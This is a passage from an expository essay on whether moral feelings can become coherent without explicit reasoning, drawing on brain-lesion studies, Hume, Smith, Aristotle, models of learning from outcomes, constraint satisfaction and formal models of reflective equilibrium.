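These results also don't show that feeling alone produced the order. A participant could have made transitive choices because one option felt worse than another, because she always applied a principle such as saving the most lives, or because she remembered her earlier answers. A better test would vary people's reliance on feeling, as Lee and colleagues did, but use moral cases instead of gadgets.

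People can also be consistent within one task and inconsistent between two. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can reverse completely from one task to another, and suggests that people sometimes construct these judgements on the spot. Someone might consistently prefer x to y when she chooses between them, but give y the higher score when she rates them one at a time. Each set of answers could be transitive even though the two sets conflict.

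### Damage to a region that tracks value

Brain injuries are another source of evidence about what feeling contributes to choice. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the *somatic-marker hypothesis*, which holds that considering an option that has turned out badly before brings back a bodily response, such as a sinking stomach. This response marks the option as bad before the person has reasoned about it. Someone who lacked these signals could reason well and still make poor decisions, because nothing would narrow down the options.

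One of Damasio's patients, known as EVR, seems to fit this description. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes his case. EVR had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, but his basic intellectual abilities seemed intact. Yet he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, comparing menus and seating plans and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose. He also invested all his savings with a man of doubtful reputation, against his family's advice, and went bankrupt.

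Much of the experimental support comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks give large gains but even larger losses, and patients with damage to this region often fail to learn to avoid them. But Messimeris and colleagues note that people with other kinds of damage also do badly. The task is also hard to interpret, partly because a deck that looks good at first may turn out to be bad. Patients might keep choosing it because they are slow to revise what they have learned, and there is consistent evidence that they have this difficulty. In another gambling task, patients enjoyed winning money as much as other people did, and their bodies responded normally. This shows that the patients hadn't lost feeling in general, but it doesn't refute Damasio, whose hypothesis concerns the signals people get *before* they choose.

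Losing some emotional responses might even improve some decisions. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Shiv and others in which people with damage to emotion-related brain regions made better investment decisions than healthy people, because earlier gains and losses affected them less.

Studies of simple preferences test consistency more directly. Fellows and Farah (2007) asked people to choose between famous people, between colours and between foods, and found that patients with ventromedial damage made more intransitive choices than others. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows, 2012) repeated the experiment with 15 such patients, eight people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people. Participants chose between every pair of 12 fruits, then did the same for vegetables, colours, landscapes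 and puppies.

The patients with ventromedial damage contradicted their own overall rankings more often than the other two groups did. They were not significantly worse at judging which of two lines was longer or which of two men looked older, so they didn't simply have trouble comparing things. They also took no longer than healthy people to choose, which is hard to reconcile with patient EVR's hours of indecision.

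Counting circular choices can't separate noise from a lasting circular preference, so Yu and colleagues had 13 patients choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. These patients also made more circular choices than healthy people. But none of the 39 tests, one for each patient in each category, showed a significant violation of the random utility model. The few people who did violate it had no damage to this region, and nearly all the violations involved gambles.

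Yu and colleagues also used response times to model how people choose. In their model, support for one option builds up over time, with random jolts in either direction, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes support build up faster, while larger jolts make the person more likely to choose the option they usually like less. The estimated size of the jolts was 0.12 for the patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for people with other frontal damage. The speed of the build-up did not differ significantly between the groups. The patients' preferences therefore seem to have fluctuated more from one choice to the next but kept the same order. With so few patients, the tests could have missed truly circular preferences in one of them, but there is no sign that such preferences were common.

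These patients had not necessarily lost any feeling, so their results do not establish that feeling keeps preferences stable. The damaged region tracks how much people value things, which is different from producing the feelings themselves. Messimeris and colleagues find little evidence that damage to it reduces pleasure. Yu and colleagues suggest that the region may help people work out what an option is worth, but also that it may help them remember what they chose before, which would make their choices steadier without any contribution from feeling.

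### Ranking without measuring

Feeling might produce orderly choices even if it is insensitive to quantity. In *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*, Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) propose that feelings are better for judging which of several things is best than for judging how much better it is. Values are *ordinal* if they only rank options, and *cardinal* if the distances between options also mean something. Numbering three options 1, 2 and 3 gives the same ranking as numbering them 1, 2 and 100, so a purely ordinal feeling couldn't distinguish between the two. Pham and colleagues claim only that feeling is more ordinal than calculation, and they suggest that it evolved to guide choices such as whether to fight or flee, which require only a ranking.

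In one of their experiments, 130 students saw photographs of 12 people and gave each a score from 0 to 100. Some scored how excited they would be to go out for a drink with the person, and others how effective it would be to work with them on a class assignment. The researchers didn't ask either group to rank the people while scoring them, but the students scoring dates were less likely to go through the photographs in the order on the screen. When later asked to order three of the people by score, the students who had scored dates placed 2.03 correctly on average, compared with 1.62 for those who had scored project partners. Pham and colleagues suggest that this spontaneous ranking explains why people made fewer circular choices in the gadget experiments when they relied on feeling.

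They also tried to show that ranking causes scope insensitivity. In an online experiment with 815 people, some first judged pictures on qualities that call for feeling, such as a person's attractiveness or how tasty a dish looked, while others judged intelligence or ease of preparation. Everyone then said how much they would pay for a friend's used DVDs, with some considering five and others ten. Among those who had judged the pictures only in their heads, the average price was $24.16 for five DVDs and $37.45 for ten after the feeling-based task, and $24.91 for five and $58.79 for ten after the other task.

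Other participants had to put the pictures in order or give each one a score. In these groups, whether the first task had called for feeling no longer made a significant difference. The method did, as scoring made people more sensitive to quantity than ranking. Doubling the number of DVDs raised the price from about $27 to $41 among people who had ranked the pictures, and from about $24 to $45 among those who had scored them. This fits the idea that feeling reduces sensitivity to quantity by encouraging people to rank. The effects were small, though, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody actually paid for any DVDs. It also isn't obvious that the people who relied less on feeling gave better answers, since they valued the second five DVDs more highly than the first five, which is odd for used films.

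Schley and his co-authors also found that people compare amounts by rank, but they attributed this to fast processing in general. If Pham and colleagues are right that feeling in particular works this way, it can give someone a perfectly transitive ranking that still leaves some decisions open. Suppose a woman feels that it is better to save 300 villagers than 200, and better to save 200 than 100. She will never choose in a circle. But she may have to decide between saving 200 for certain and taking an even chance of saving either 300 or 100. If u(n) is the value she gives to saving n people, and she weighs outcomes by their probability, she should take the certain option when

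u(200) > ½u(300) + ½u(100)

Her ranking shows only that u(300) is greater than u(200) and that u(200) is greater than u(100). Whether the inequality holds depends on whether going from 100 to 200 matters more to her than going from 200 to 300, and she may not be able to tell that from her feelings.

Similarly, if a charity's letter mentions only one group of villagers, she has nothing to rank them against. If two letters arrive together, she will see at once which group is larger, but she still won't know how much more to send that group.

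## How feelings can become coherent without explicit reasoning

The third premise is that only systematic reasoning can find and repair conflicts among feelings. Any other process that reliably removes these conflicts would refute it. The experiments on gadgets and artworks don't identify such a process. They show at most that some people's likings are consistent, not how they became consistent.

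Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several ways feelings could become coherent without explicit reasoning. People may look at a case from someone else's position, train themselves until they enjoy what they used to find hard, learn from how their actions turn out, or adjust their judgements to fit together without noticing. All of these involve some kind of thought, so someone who believes coherence requires systematic reasoning can ask whether they are forms of it.

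### Taking another viewpoint

Sympathy weakens with distance. In the *Treatise*, Hume observes that we may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, one of Julius Caesar's assassins, whom Hume calls a renowned patriot. We still don't say that the servant has the better character. Hume argues that when we judge someone's character, we set aside our own position and sympathise with the people who deal with that person. He calls this taking up a general point of view. We also know, he says, that Brutus would have impressed us more if we had met him. Hume compares judging character to judging a beautiful face, which gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, although nobody thinks it has become less beautiful.

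Suppose a baker's assistant likes her because she pays him well, while a rival baker resents her because she has taken half his customers. Their feelings conflict because each man is responding to how she affects him. If both imagine how she affects everyone who deals with her, they will be responding to the same facts, and their feelings should move closer together. The same correction can work within one person. Someone who enjoyed a politician's rudeness while they were allies, but hates it now that they have fallen out, could think about the politician's staff, who have put up with it all along. The feeling is still sympathy, but it now responds to a different group of people.

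Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, interprets Hume's sympathy as a kind of simulated experience of other people's situations and of one's own possible future. He thinks this explains why people come to approve of what is generally beneficial, not only what benefits them now, without innate moral principles.

Hume admits that our feelings often don't change when we try to look beyond our own position. The way we talk changes more reliably, because people could hardly discuss anyone's character if each spoke only from his own point of view. A donor may therefore say sincerely that a hungry child abroad matters as much as one next door, yet feel almost nothing for the child abroad and give according to that feeling. Her statements now agree with each other, but her choices, which show what she values, haven't changed.

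Hume's friend Adam Smith developed the idea further in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. Smith thinks we can weigh our own interests fairly against someone else's only by looking at both as a third person with no connection to either of us would. He calls this person the impartial spectator, and he compares the correction to judging size by sight. From where he writes, a vast landscape of woods and mountains seems no bigger than the window, and he can judge the real proportions only by imagining himself equally far from both. Practice has made this so easy that he hardly notices doing it, and he believes the same is true of the moral correction. If so, we usually take up the spectator's viewpoint automatically.

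But Smith also gives an example that sounds less automatic. He imagines a European who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith considers benevolence too weak to explain this and credits "reason, principle, conscience". Perhaps people do need explicit thought to take up an unfamiliar viewpoint, or to remember to do so during a quarrel. But imagining how something looks to a bystander isn't the same as comparing principles to find conflicts, so it need not be systematic reasoning even when it is deliberate.

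Taking the spectator's viewpoint only resolves conflicts that come from a person's own position. If telling the truth would hurt a friend, a spectator who cares about both honesty and kindness may be as torn as anyone else. It also requires a prior view about which facts are merely facts about someone's position. Smith thinks a father's greater grief for his own son than for a neighbour's is not a distortion of perspective, and that we would strongly disapprove of a father who felt no difference. He may well be right, but he is relying on a feeling about fathers to decide what the spectator should overlook.

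Smith also doubted that people can take up the viewpoint when they most need it. Anger distorts their view while they are acting, and afterwards they avoid examining what they did, because it is unpleasant to think badly of oneself. His remedy is general rules, which people form by noticing what they approve and disapprove of in particular cases. They can then follow these rules when they are too angry to judge well. Smith therefore gives explicit principles a supporting role, although he derives them from feelings.

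### Training feelings

Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, as they become builders by building. At first a child may share her toys only because a parent tells her to, and may hate it. With enough practice, she comes to enjoy it. Aristotle treats this change in feeling as the sign that she has acquired a virtue and isn't just behaving well. Since she has practised sharing toys, cake and turns on the swing, she should come to feel much the same way about sharing each of them, without knowing any principle of fairness.

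Aristotle sees that this looks circular, because it seems the child must already be just to do just things. He answers that a person can produce something grammatical by chance, or with someone else's help, before knowing any grammar. A learner can therefore follow a standard that only the teacher understands.

But training can only pass on whatever coherence the practice has. Aristotle points out that playing the lyre makes bad players as well as good ones. A family that insists on honesty between relatives and laughs about cheating customers will teach a child to feel comfortable with both. Aristotle also compares someone with good natural tendencies but no understanding to a powerful body without sight, which falls all the harder when it moves. The understanding he means is practical wisdom, which includes deliberation. But he says the final decision about a particular case depends on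 perception, so he isn't simply asking people to work from principles.

The Chinese philosopher Kongzi (Confucius) describes what such training might achieve. In the *Analects*, he recalls setting his heart on learning at fifteen, and says that at seventy he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping propriety. James Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, takes this as a picture of someone whose feelings have become perfectly attuned to what is right. Kongzi no longer had to check his desires against a rule, because none of them broke it. But he reached this state after more than fifty years of learning. His example suggests that reasoning may become unnecessary once a person's feelings are in order, but it is weak evidence that feelings can reach that state without reasoning.

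### Noticing when a feeling doesn't fit

Hutton thinks it would be unwise to rely on the existence of such sages. He calls an emotion *fitting* if its object really has the corresponding quality. Indignation is fitting if the deed was wrong, and admiration is fitting if the thing is excellent. Ordinary people's emotions are often not fitting. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men kiss in public, although they are doing nothing wrong. Irrelevant influences can also distort emotions. A hangover or an irritating sound can put someone in a bad mood, and they may then take offence at a harmless remark. Hutton treats the experimental evidence for these influences as provisional, because many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate.

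His solution leaves the emotions as they are and changes how people use them. He illustrates this with two women who have the same eyesight. By day, 99 per cent of what they see is accurate, but at night only 50 per cent is. One believes everything she sees, so 74.5 per cent of her beliefs are right if she sees equally often by day and by night. The other suspends judgement in the dark, and 99 per cent of her beliefs are right.

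People can treat some signs about their emotions as the second woman treats darkness. One is a negative feeling about the emotion itself, such as embarrassment at having become indignant, and another is a feeling of doubt. In Hutton's example, Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, 800 fitting and 200 unfitting. She forms no belief when an emotion is accompanied by embarrassment or something like it, which happens with 160 of the unfitting emotions and 40 of the fitting ones. Doubt stops her from forming beliefs based on another 32 unfitting emotions and 8 fitting ones.

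The last column of the table uses Amina's accuracy to measure her coherence. It gives the chance that she will reach opposite verdicts on two cases that deserve the same one. If a share p of her beliefs are false and her mistakes are independent, that chance is 2p(1 − p).

| Signs that Amina heeds | Beliefs formed | True beliefs | Share true | Chance of opposite verdicts on two like cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
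| None | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 32% |
| Embarrassment | 800 | 760 | 95% | 9.5% |
| Embarrassment and doubt | 760 | 752 | 98.9% | 2% |

Amina has removed most of the conflicts among her judgements without comparing any two cases or stating a principle, but this has left her with no opinion on 240 of the 1,000 cases. As with the student who couldn't rank the two schools, these gaps needn't harm her.

The result doesn't depend much on how often embarrassment accompanies a fitting emotion. Hutton's figures imply that it accompanies only 5 per cent of her fitting emotions. If it accompanied 20 per cent, she would still be right 94 per cent of the time by relying on embarrassment alone, but she would suspend judgement in 320 cases instead of 200.

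It matters much more whether the warnings fail in the same cases as the emotions. Suppose that half of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions come from a prejudice that everyone she knows shares, so she never feels embarrassed by them, and that embarrassment catches 80 of the other 100. She would then form 760 true beliefs and 120 false ones, so 86 per cent of her beliefs would be true. Most of her mistakes wouldn't show up as conflicts between her beliefs either, because she would condemn the same people in every case. Hutton accepts that his method can't help someone whose upbringing has left her emotions badly out of line with the moral truth.

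Other people can help if they don't share the prejudice. Hutton calculates that if two people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing that an emotion is unfitting, the chance that at least one will notice is 99.75 per cent. An unexplained mood is another useful sign that an emotion may not fit. A traveller who has been robbed and cheated has some reason to be suspicious of the next stranger, but a neighbour's lawnmower whining all morning doesn't give someone a reason to be angry at the next person who speaks to him.

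One of Hutton's signs comes closer to systematic reasoning. A woman may be indignant about one remark but see no relevant difference between it and another she considers harmless. Noticing this requires her to compare cases, though she may do it in a moment and without any theory about which remarks are wrong. Hutton thinks most people are good at noticing such clashes. He also suggests that a person's judgements could improve in stages, as an early set of mostly correct beliefs exposes some unfitting emotions and so leads to a better set.

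Eckl (2025) takes a more demanding view in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, arguing that if moral thinking can't avoid using feelings, people have to be especially careful to keep those feelings free from bias. This requires more distance from the feelings and more re-examination. The worry is a good one when a prejudice causes no embarrassment or doubt, because someone then has to look for it. It is less clear that Amina needs to re-examine indignation that neither she nor anyone else has found a reason to question.

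### Learning from outcomes

People also adjust their feelings to how things turn out. A single line describes the simplest version of this process:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is how good or bad an action feels, and r is how good or bad its result was this time. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the feeling. In an example from Cushman (2013), an action's value rises from 1.3 to 1.5 after a result worth 2.0. The result was 0.7 above the expected value and the value rose by 0.2, so α is about 0.29. The learner doesn't need to remember earlier results, because V is a running average that gives more weight to recent ones.

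This rule can bring two feelings into line without anyone comparing them. Suppose a woman instantly likes the neighbour on her left and dislikes the one on her right, so she values lending tools to the first at 1 and to the second at −1. In fact both neighbours are equally careful and grateful, so every loan is worth 0.5. With α at 0.2, each loan removes a fifth of the remaining error in her value for that neighbour. After ten loans to each, the values are about 0.55 and 0.34. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to about 0.2 without her ever thinking about the two neighbours together, which is the kind of repair that the third premise rules out.

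Cushman distinguishes two ways of learning from outcomes, which machine learning researchers first identified. A *model-free* learner stores only how good each action is in each situation. Cushman imagines a creature crossing a grid to reach a reward. The first time it steps from the neighbouring square onto the goal, that step gains value. Later, the step that leads to the neighbouring square gains value too, and so on back towards the start. The creature ends up taking an efficient path without knowing where any of its steps will lead. A *model-based* learner builds a map of what leads to what and chooses by working out the consequences. Cushman says that this corresponds to what we ordinarily recognise as reasoning. It takes far more computation than model-free learning when there are many possible steps.

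A model-free feeling lags when consequences change. For example, suppose a nurse's old hospital punished anyone who reported a mistake, so reporting has a value of −1 for her. She moves to a hospital that thanks people for reporting, which is worth 1. With α again at 0.2, the value is −0.60 after her first report, −0.28 after the second, −0.02 after the third and 0.18 after the fourth. So reporting feels bad each of the first four times, even if she has known the new policy since her first day. If the feeling stops her from reporting at all, she never experiences the better result and the value stays at −1.

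A larger α would shorten the delay but make her feelings less stable. When results vary at random around a fixed average, her feeling fluctuates about a third as much as the results if α is 0.2, and nearly three-fifths as much if α is 0.5.

Cushman describes rats with a similar problem. Researchers teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest, and then put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat presses again even though it no longer wants the food. Under others its behaviour fits the model-based pattern better, which suggests that rats can learn in both ways.

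People may carry learned aversions into their moral judgements. In an experiment by Cushman and others, participants performed harmless imitations of violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar movements that didn't look harmful. Such narrowing is a sign of aversion. In later studies, people said how upset they would feel about acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife. Those who were more averse to these acts also judged other people more harshly for sacrificing one person to save several in dilemmas such as the trolley cases, even when the questions were asked two years apart. Distress at seeing someone else injured predicted these judgements weakly or not at all.

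Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, uses this idea to explain why people judge two versions of the footbridge case differently. In one, someone pushes a large man onto the track. In the other, they flip a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. He dies and the five workers survive in both cases, but people are much less willing to approve of pushing. On her account, children learn early that pushing people leads to tears and punishment, whereas flipping a switch has no such history. A reflex to hold back from anything likely to cause screams and blood may strengthen the effect. If she is right, learning from outcomes caused the conflict between the two judgements, because it attached a feeling to a type of act based on its past results, even though both acts have the same result here.

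This explanation is incomplete. Many people would flinch at cutting into a stranger's body without thinking that surgeons do anything wrong, so a moral judgement must involve more than a learned aversion. There is also little direct evidence that differences in people's histories of reward and punishment cause differences in their moral judgements.

The lag can also be shorter than in the nurse's figures. According to Crockett, children learn from warnings as well as from experience, and a person can retrain a model-free value by imagining what an action would lead to. Cushman reviews evidence that people update these values from rewards they only hear about, such as what they would have won by choosing differently. The nurse might therefore feel better about reporting after seeing a colleague thanked for it. She would be using a model of the hospital to change her feeling, but she wouldn't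 have to look for conflicts among her principles.

Railton goes further in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), drawing on research that describes emotion as part of a flexible learning system to argue against the view that moral intuitions are automatic, push-button responses. His *Moral Learning* reviews experiments in which rats seem to do more than repeat what has worked before. While a rat rests, its brain activity retraces routes through a maze, including some the rat has never taken, and begins to put together shortcuts. When the rat reaches an important choice of path, the activity runs briefly ahead down each one. If human feelings draw on similar models, they might respond to changed consequences at once, and the nurse's reluctance might disappear when she understood how her new hospital worked.

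This is plausible for some feelings, but the maze gives unusually good feedback. The rat soon finds out whether there is food at the end, whereas a donor may never learn what her money did. Regular feedback is one of the main conditions for trusting expert intuition. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that, even if sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions, philosophers who appeal to them still need to give reasons for trusting them.

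What people learn also depends on what they find rewarding. According to Cushman, social rewards such as seeing a rival suffer or being praised for giving to charity affect the brain much as money and juice do. Someone who enjoyed every act of revenge could learn to feel the same way about all of them, which would make her feelings more coherent but no better.

### Judgements that adjust to each other

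The neighbours' loans and the nurse's reports changed one feeling at a time, but a person's judgements may also change together. Someone planning the seating at a wedding moves guests around until as many demands as possible are met, since some guests want to sit together and others can't stand each other. Psychologists call this constraint satisfaction, and propose that the mind does something similar with judgements that support or conflict with one another, mostly without explicit steps.

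The philosopher Paul Thagard developed this into a theory of emotional coherence in *Coherence in Thought and Action* (2000). In his theory, people accept or reject ideas and also attach good or bad feelings to them, and both the judgments and the feelings spread between connected ideas. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell apply constraint satisfaction to ordinary moral thought in *Deontological Coherence* (2016). On their account, people reach a verdict by fitting together duties, rights, facts, intentions and emotions, and principles and verdicts about cases can change each other. For example, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which most of them rejected saving the greater number. Afterwards, the participants believed less strongly in a principle of doing the most good, and the change lasted several hours.

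A network of three judgements shows how this could work. Maya's friend Tom misses her birthday dinner and says his train was cancelled. She has to judge whether he was careless, whether her anger is fair and whether the train was really cancelled. The first two judgements support each other, and each conflicts with the third. Her confidence in each judgement ranges from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly).

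In each round, all three judgements change at once. A judgement's new value is its old value plus half the difference between the total for the judgements that support it and the total for those that conflict with it. Values cannot go above 1 or below −1. In the first round, the judgement about the train starts at 0.3, and the two that conflict with it add up to 0.6, so it falls by half of that, 0.3, to zero.

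| Judgement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom was careless | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 1 |
| My anger is fair | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1 |
| The train was cancelled | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −1 |

Maya started out slightly inclined to believe all three, which was incoherent. She ends up certain that Tom was careless and that he lied about the train. Her judgements now support one another perfectly, although she has learned nothing new about the train.

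A small difference at the start could have reversed the verdict. Maya ends up condemning Tom if the first two judgements together initially outweigh the third, and forgiving him if the third outweighs them. With the other starting values unchanged, the tipping point is a confidence of 0.6 in the cancellation. At 0.59 she would become certain that he lied, and at 0.61 that he told the truth.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Holyoak and Dan Simon report shifts like Maya's in real judgements. They first asked students how far they agreed with several separate arguments. The students then read about and decided a case in which a company had sued an investor for posting a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The arguments were mixed, and some concerned whether a bulletin board was more like a newspaper, which is responsible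 for what it prints, or a telephone network, which isn't responsible for what callers say.

When the students rated the arguments again after reaching a verdict, those who sided with the investor found the arguments for him stronger than before and the arguments against him weaker. Those who sided with the company shifted the other way. The students' memories of their original ratings also shifted towards the verdict they had chosen, and the change affected how they decided a second case about different legal issues. Their judgments had become more consistent, partly because they had changed their view of the evidence to suit the verdict.

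Moral judgements seem to be open to the same kind of pressure. *Moral Coherence Processes*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, builds on Haidt's view that people usually reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it afterwards. An earlier paper by Liu and Ditto, *What Dilemma?* (2013), shows that people's beliefs about the facts can also change to fit the verdict. People who read an essay about whether capital punishment was right or wrong in itself changed their beliefs about its costs and benefits, even though the essay didn't discuss them. Someone who thinks executions are wrong but deter murder has a hard choice. She can avoid it by coming to believe that they don't deter anyone, and she may not notice that she has changed her mind.

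Constraint satisfaction therefore repairs conflicts without systematic reasoning, but it may make judgements support each other better while also making them depend more on irrelevant features. If Maya had been in a better mood when Tom rang, her confidence that her anger was fair might have started at 0.05 instead of 0.4. She would then have forgiven him, even though his excuse and her initial belief about the train were the same. In either mood her judgements would have fitted together perfectly, but the two sets would have contradicted each other.

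Maya could protect herself by looking up the train. If she found that it had been cancelled and held that judgement at 1, the other two would fall to −1 even if she had started out almost certain of both. Thagard's models of how people weigh explanations similarly include constant support for what people have observed, which makes it harder for a favoured conclusion to override the evidence. Maya can look up the train without comparing any principles, but she has to do it before she becomes so sure of Tom's guilt that she no longer thinks to look.

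## What systematic reasoning adds, and how often it only defends feelings

Maya's judgements about the missed dinner came to fit together without her choosing which ones to change. Systematic reasoning is meant to let her choose. The third premise holds only if such reasoning repairs conflicts that nothing else can. Its defenders' case also depends on people reasoning this way, rather than just looking for arguments for what they already feel.

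### Adjusting judgements and principles

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace reflective equilibrium to Nelson Goodman, who used the method to justify rules of inference, and to John Rawls, who named it and brought it into ethics. Goodman observed that people change a rule of logic if it allows an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. He thought this circle was virtuous, because rules and inferences justify each other by coming into agreement.

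Rawls starts from what he calls considered judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes these as judgements a person makes when she is well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend to new cases. If a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they agree.

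Suppose a teacher thinks all pupils should get the same time in an exam, but also thinks a boy with a broken wrist should get longer. She is surer about the boy, so she changes her principle to giving every pupil the same chance to show what they know. The new principle also implies something she hadn't considered, that a girl still learning English should get extra time in history. If she accepts this, the principle has extended her judgement to a new case, and if she can't, she has to revise the principle again.

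Rawls's starting point excludes judgements made in panic or rage, but not all feeling, since someone can be calmly indignant. It also excludes judgements made with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence in a judgement is no reason to discard it before reflection begins. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right views who faintly feels the appeal of equality. If he leaves that feeling out because he is unsure of it, he loses the judgement most likely to correct the others.

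### A formal model

The usual descriptions of the method don't specify how well a principle has to fit, or how much a person should give up for a better fit. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) therefore presents a version that a computer can run. This version starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a record of which sentences imply or rule out which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles. Her commitments may contradict one another in ways she hasn't noticed, but the principles in a theory must be consistent.

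The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities. *Account* is how closely the implications of the theory match the commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when the theory has few principles and many implications. *Faithfulness* is higher when the person has kept more of the judgements she started with. Improving one of these can make another worse, so the overall score is a weighted sum:

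score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

The weights a, s and f add up to 1. The person first chooses the theory that scores best given her commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and so on until neither changes. No step can lower her score, and the process always ends.

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate this with seven sentences defined only by the logical links between them. Two principles about helping and the five judgements below have the same links.

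| Judgement | "Help those closest to you first" | "Help whoever needs it most" |
|---|---|---|
| If your sister and a stranger are in equal need, help your sister | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| Pay for your sister's filling before a stranger's sight-saving operation | Implies it | Rules it out |
| Pay for your sister's emergency surgery before a stranger's filling | Implies it | Implies it |
| Feed a starving stranger before paying your brother's parking fine | Rules it out | Implies it |
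| Help the needier of two strangers | Leaves it open | Implies it |

Suppose a woman starts by accepting all five judgements. They don't contradict each other, but neither principle implies all of them. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. In the run they describe, she would first adopt two principles, helping whoever needs it most and helping her sister when needs are equal. This would lead her to reverse her judgement about the filling. She would then drop the principle about her sister because her theory is simpler without it. Finally, she would drop the judgement about equal need because her theory no longer implies it.

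The scores explain why she doesn't stop at two principles. Each quality's score is 1 minus the square of its shortfall. For systematicity, the shortfall is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory settles. For faithfulness, it is the number of starting judgements she has dropped or reversed, divided by seven.

| Where she could end up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall score |
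|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgements, each as its own principle | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.820 |
| Need first, and her sister when needs are equal | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| Need first, and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.992 |

The last two scores are very close, and need alone scores higher than the two principles together only if systematicity has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. With these weights, she gives up a judgement about her sister that contradicted nothing, just because it needed its own principle. Kagan, who rejects moral distinctions that nothing more general explains, might call this progress, while Zhao could reasonably call it a loss, on the view that justification has to stop somewhere.

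At the first step, the principle about closeness, together with the judgement about two strangers, would have scored equally well, and the model breaks such ties at random. If it had picked that pair, she would have ended up paying her brother's parking fine before feeding the starving stranger. Someone can therefore start from the same judgements, make no mistakes, and reach either of two opposite views.

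Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of starting judgements, and it reached the highest possible score in 95 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of those ended in what they call a full equilibrium, where the theory implies everything the person accepts and nothing else. When they kept their four original examples and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

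A later technical report tested how well four versions of the model remove contradictions, in its chapter *Consistency*. When the starting judgements contained a hidden contradiction, 42 to 64 per cent of the end points of the process were free of contradiction, depending on the version. When the starting judgements were consistent, the process introduced a contradiction in fewer than 5 per cent. In the two versions that count every mismatch equally, the process always removed contradictions if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if it had less. A person can't rely on this kind of systematic reasoning to repair conflicts unless she cares more about how well her views fit together than about keeping the ones she had.

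These runs used lists of only 6 to 9 sentences, not counting their negations. According to *Summary*, the closing chapter of the report, a reconstruction of one famous paper on trolley cases needs 25 sentences. Since a person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view on it, there are 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, possible sets of commitments. Nobody could compare them all, and it isn't clear that the results for short lists carry over to long ones.

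Other researchers have asked whether the method leads different people to the same views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member reached one. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe two later studies with more encouraging results. Andreas Freivogel found that people's views became more alike and more often compatible as they applied the method, although two people seldom finished with the same views. In a newer model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, groups were more likely to agree on a principle when their members heard more of each other's verdicts.

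All this work on the original model and its variants assumes that the person knows what her judgements imply, but in practice finding out is often the hardest part.

### The mere-addition case

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of a conflict that stays hidden until someone works it out. Parfit compares three possible populations. In the version below, a higher number means a better life, and any life above zero is worth living.

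| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 80, and 1,000 others at 20 | 100,000 | 50 |
| B | 2,000 people at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A. The extra people are glad to be alive, the first thousand lose nothing, and the two groups live so far apart that neither knows about the other, so neither is treating the other unjustly. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. But A seems better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B.

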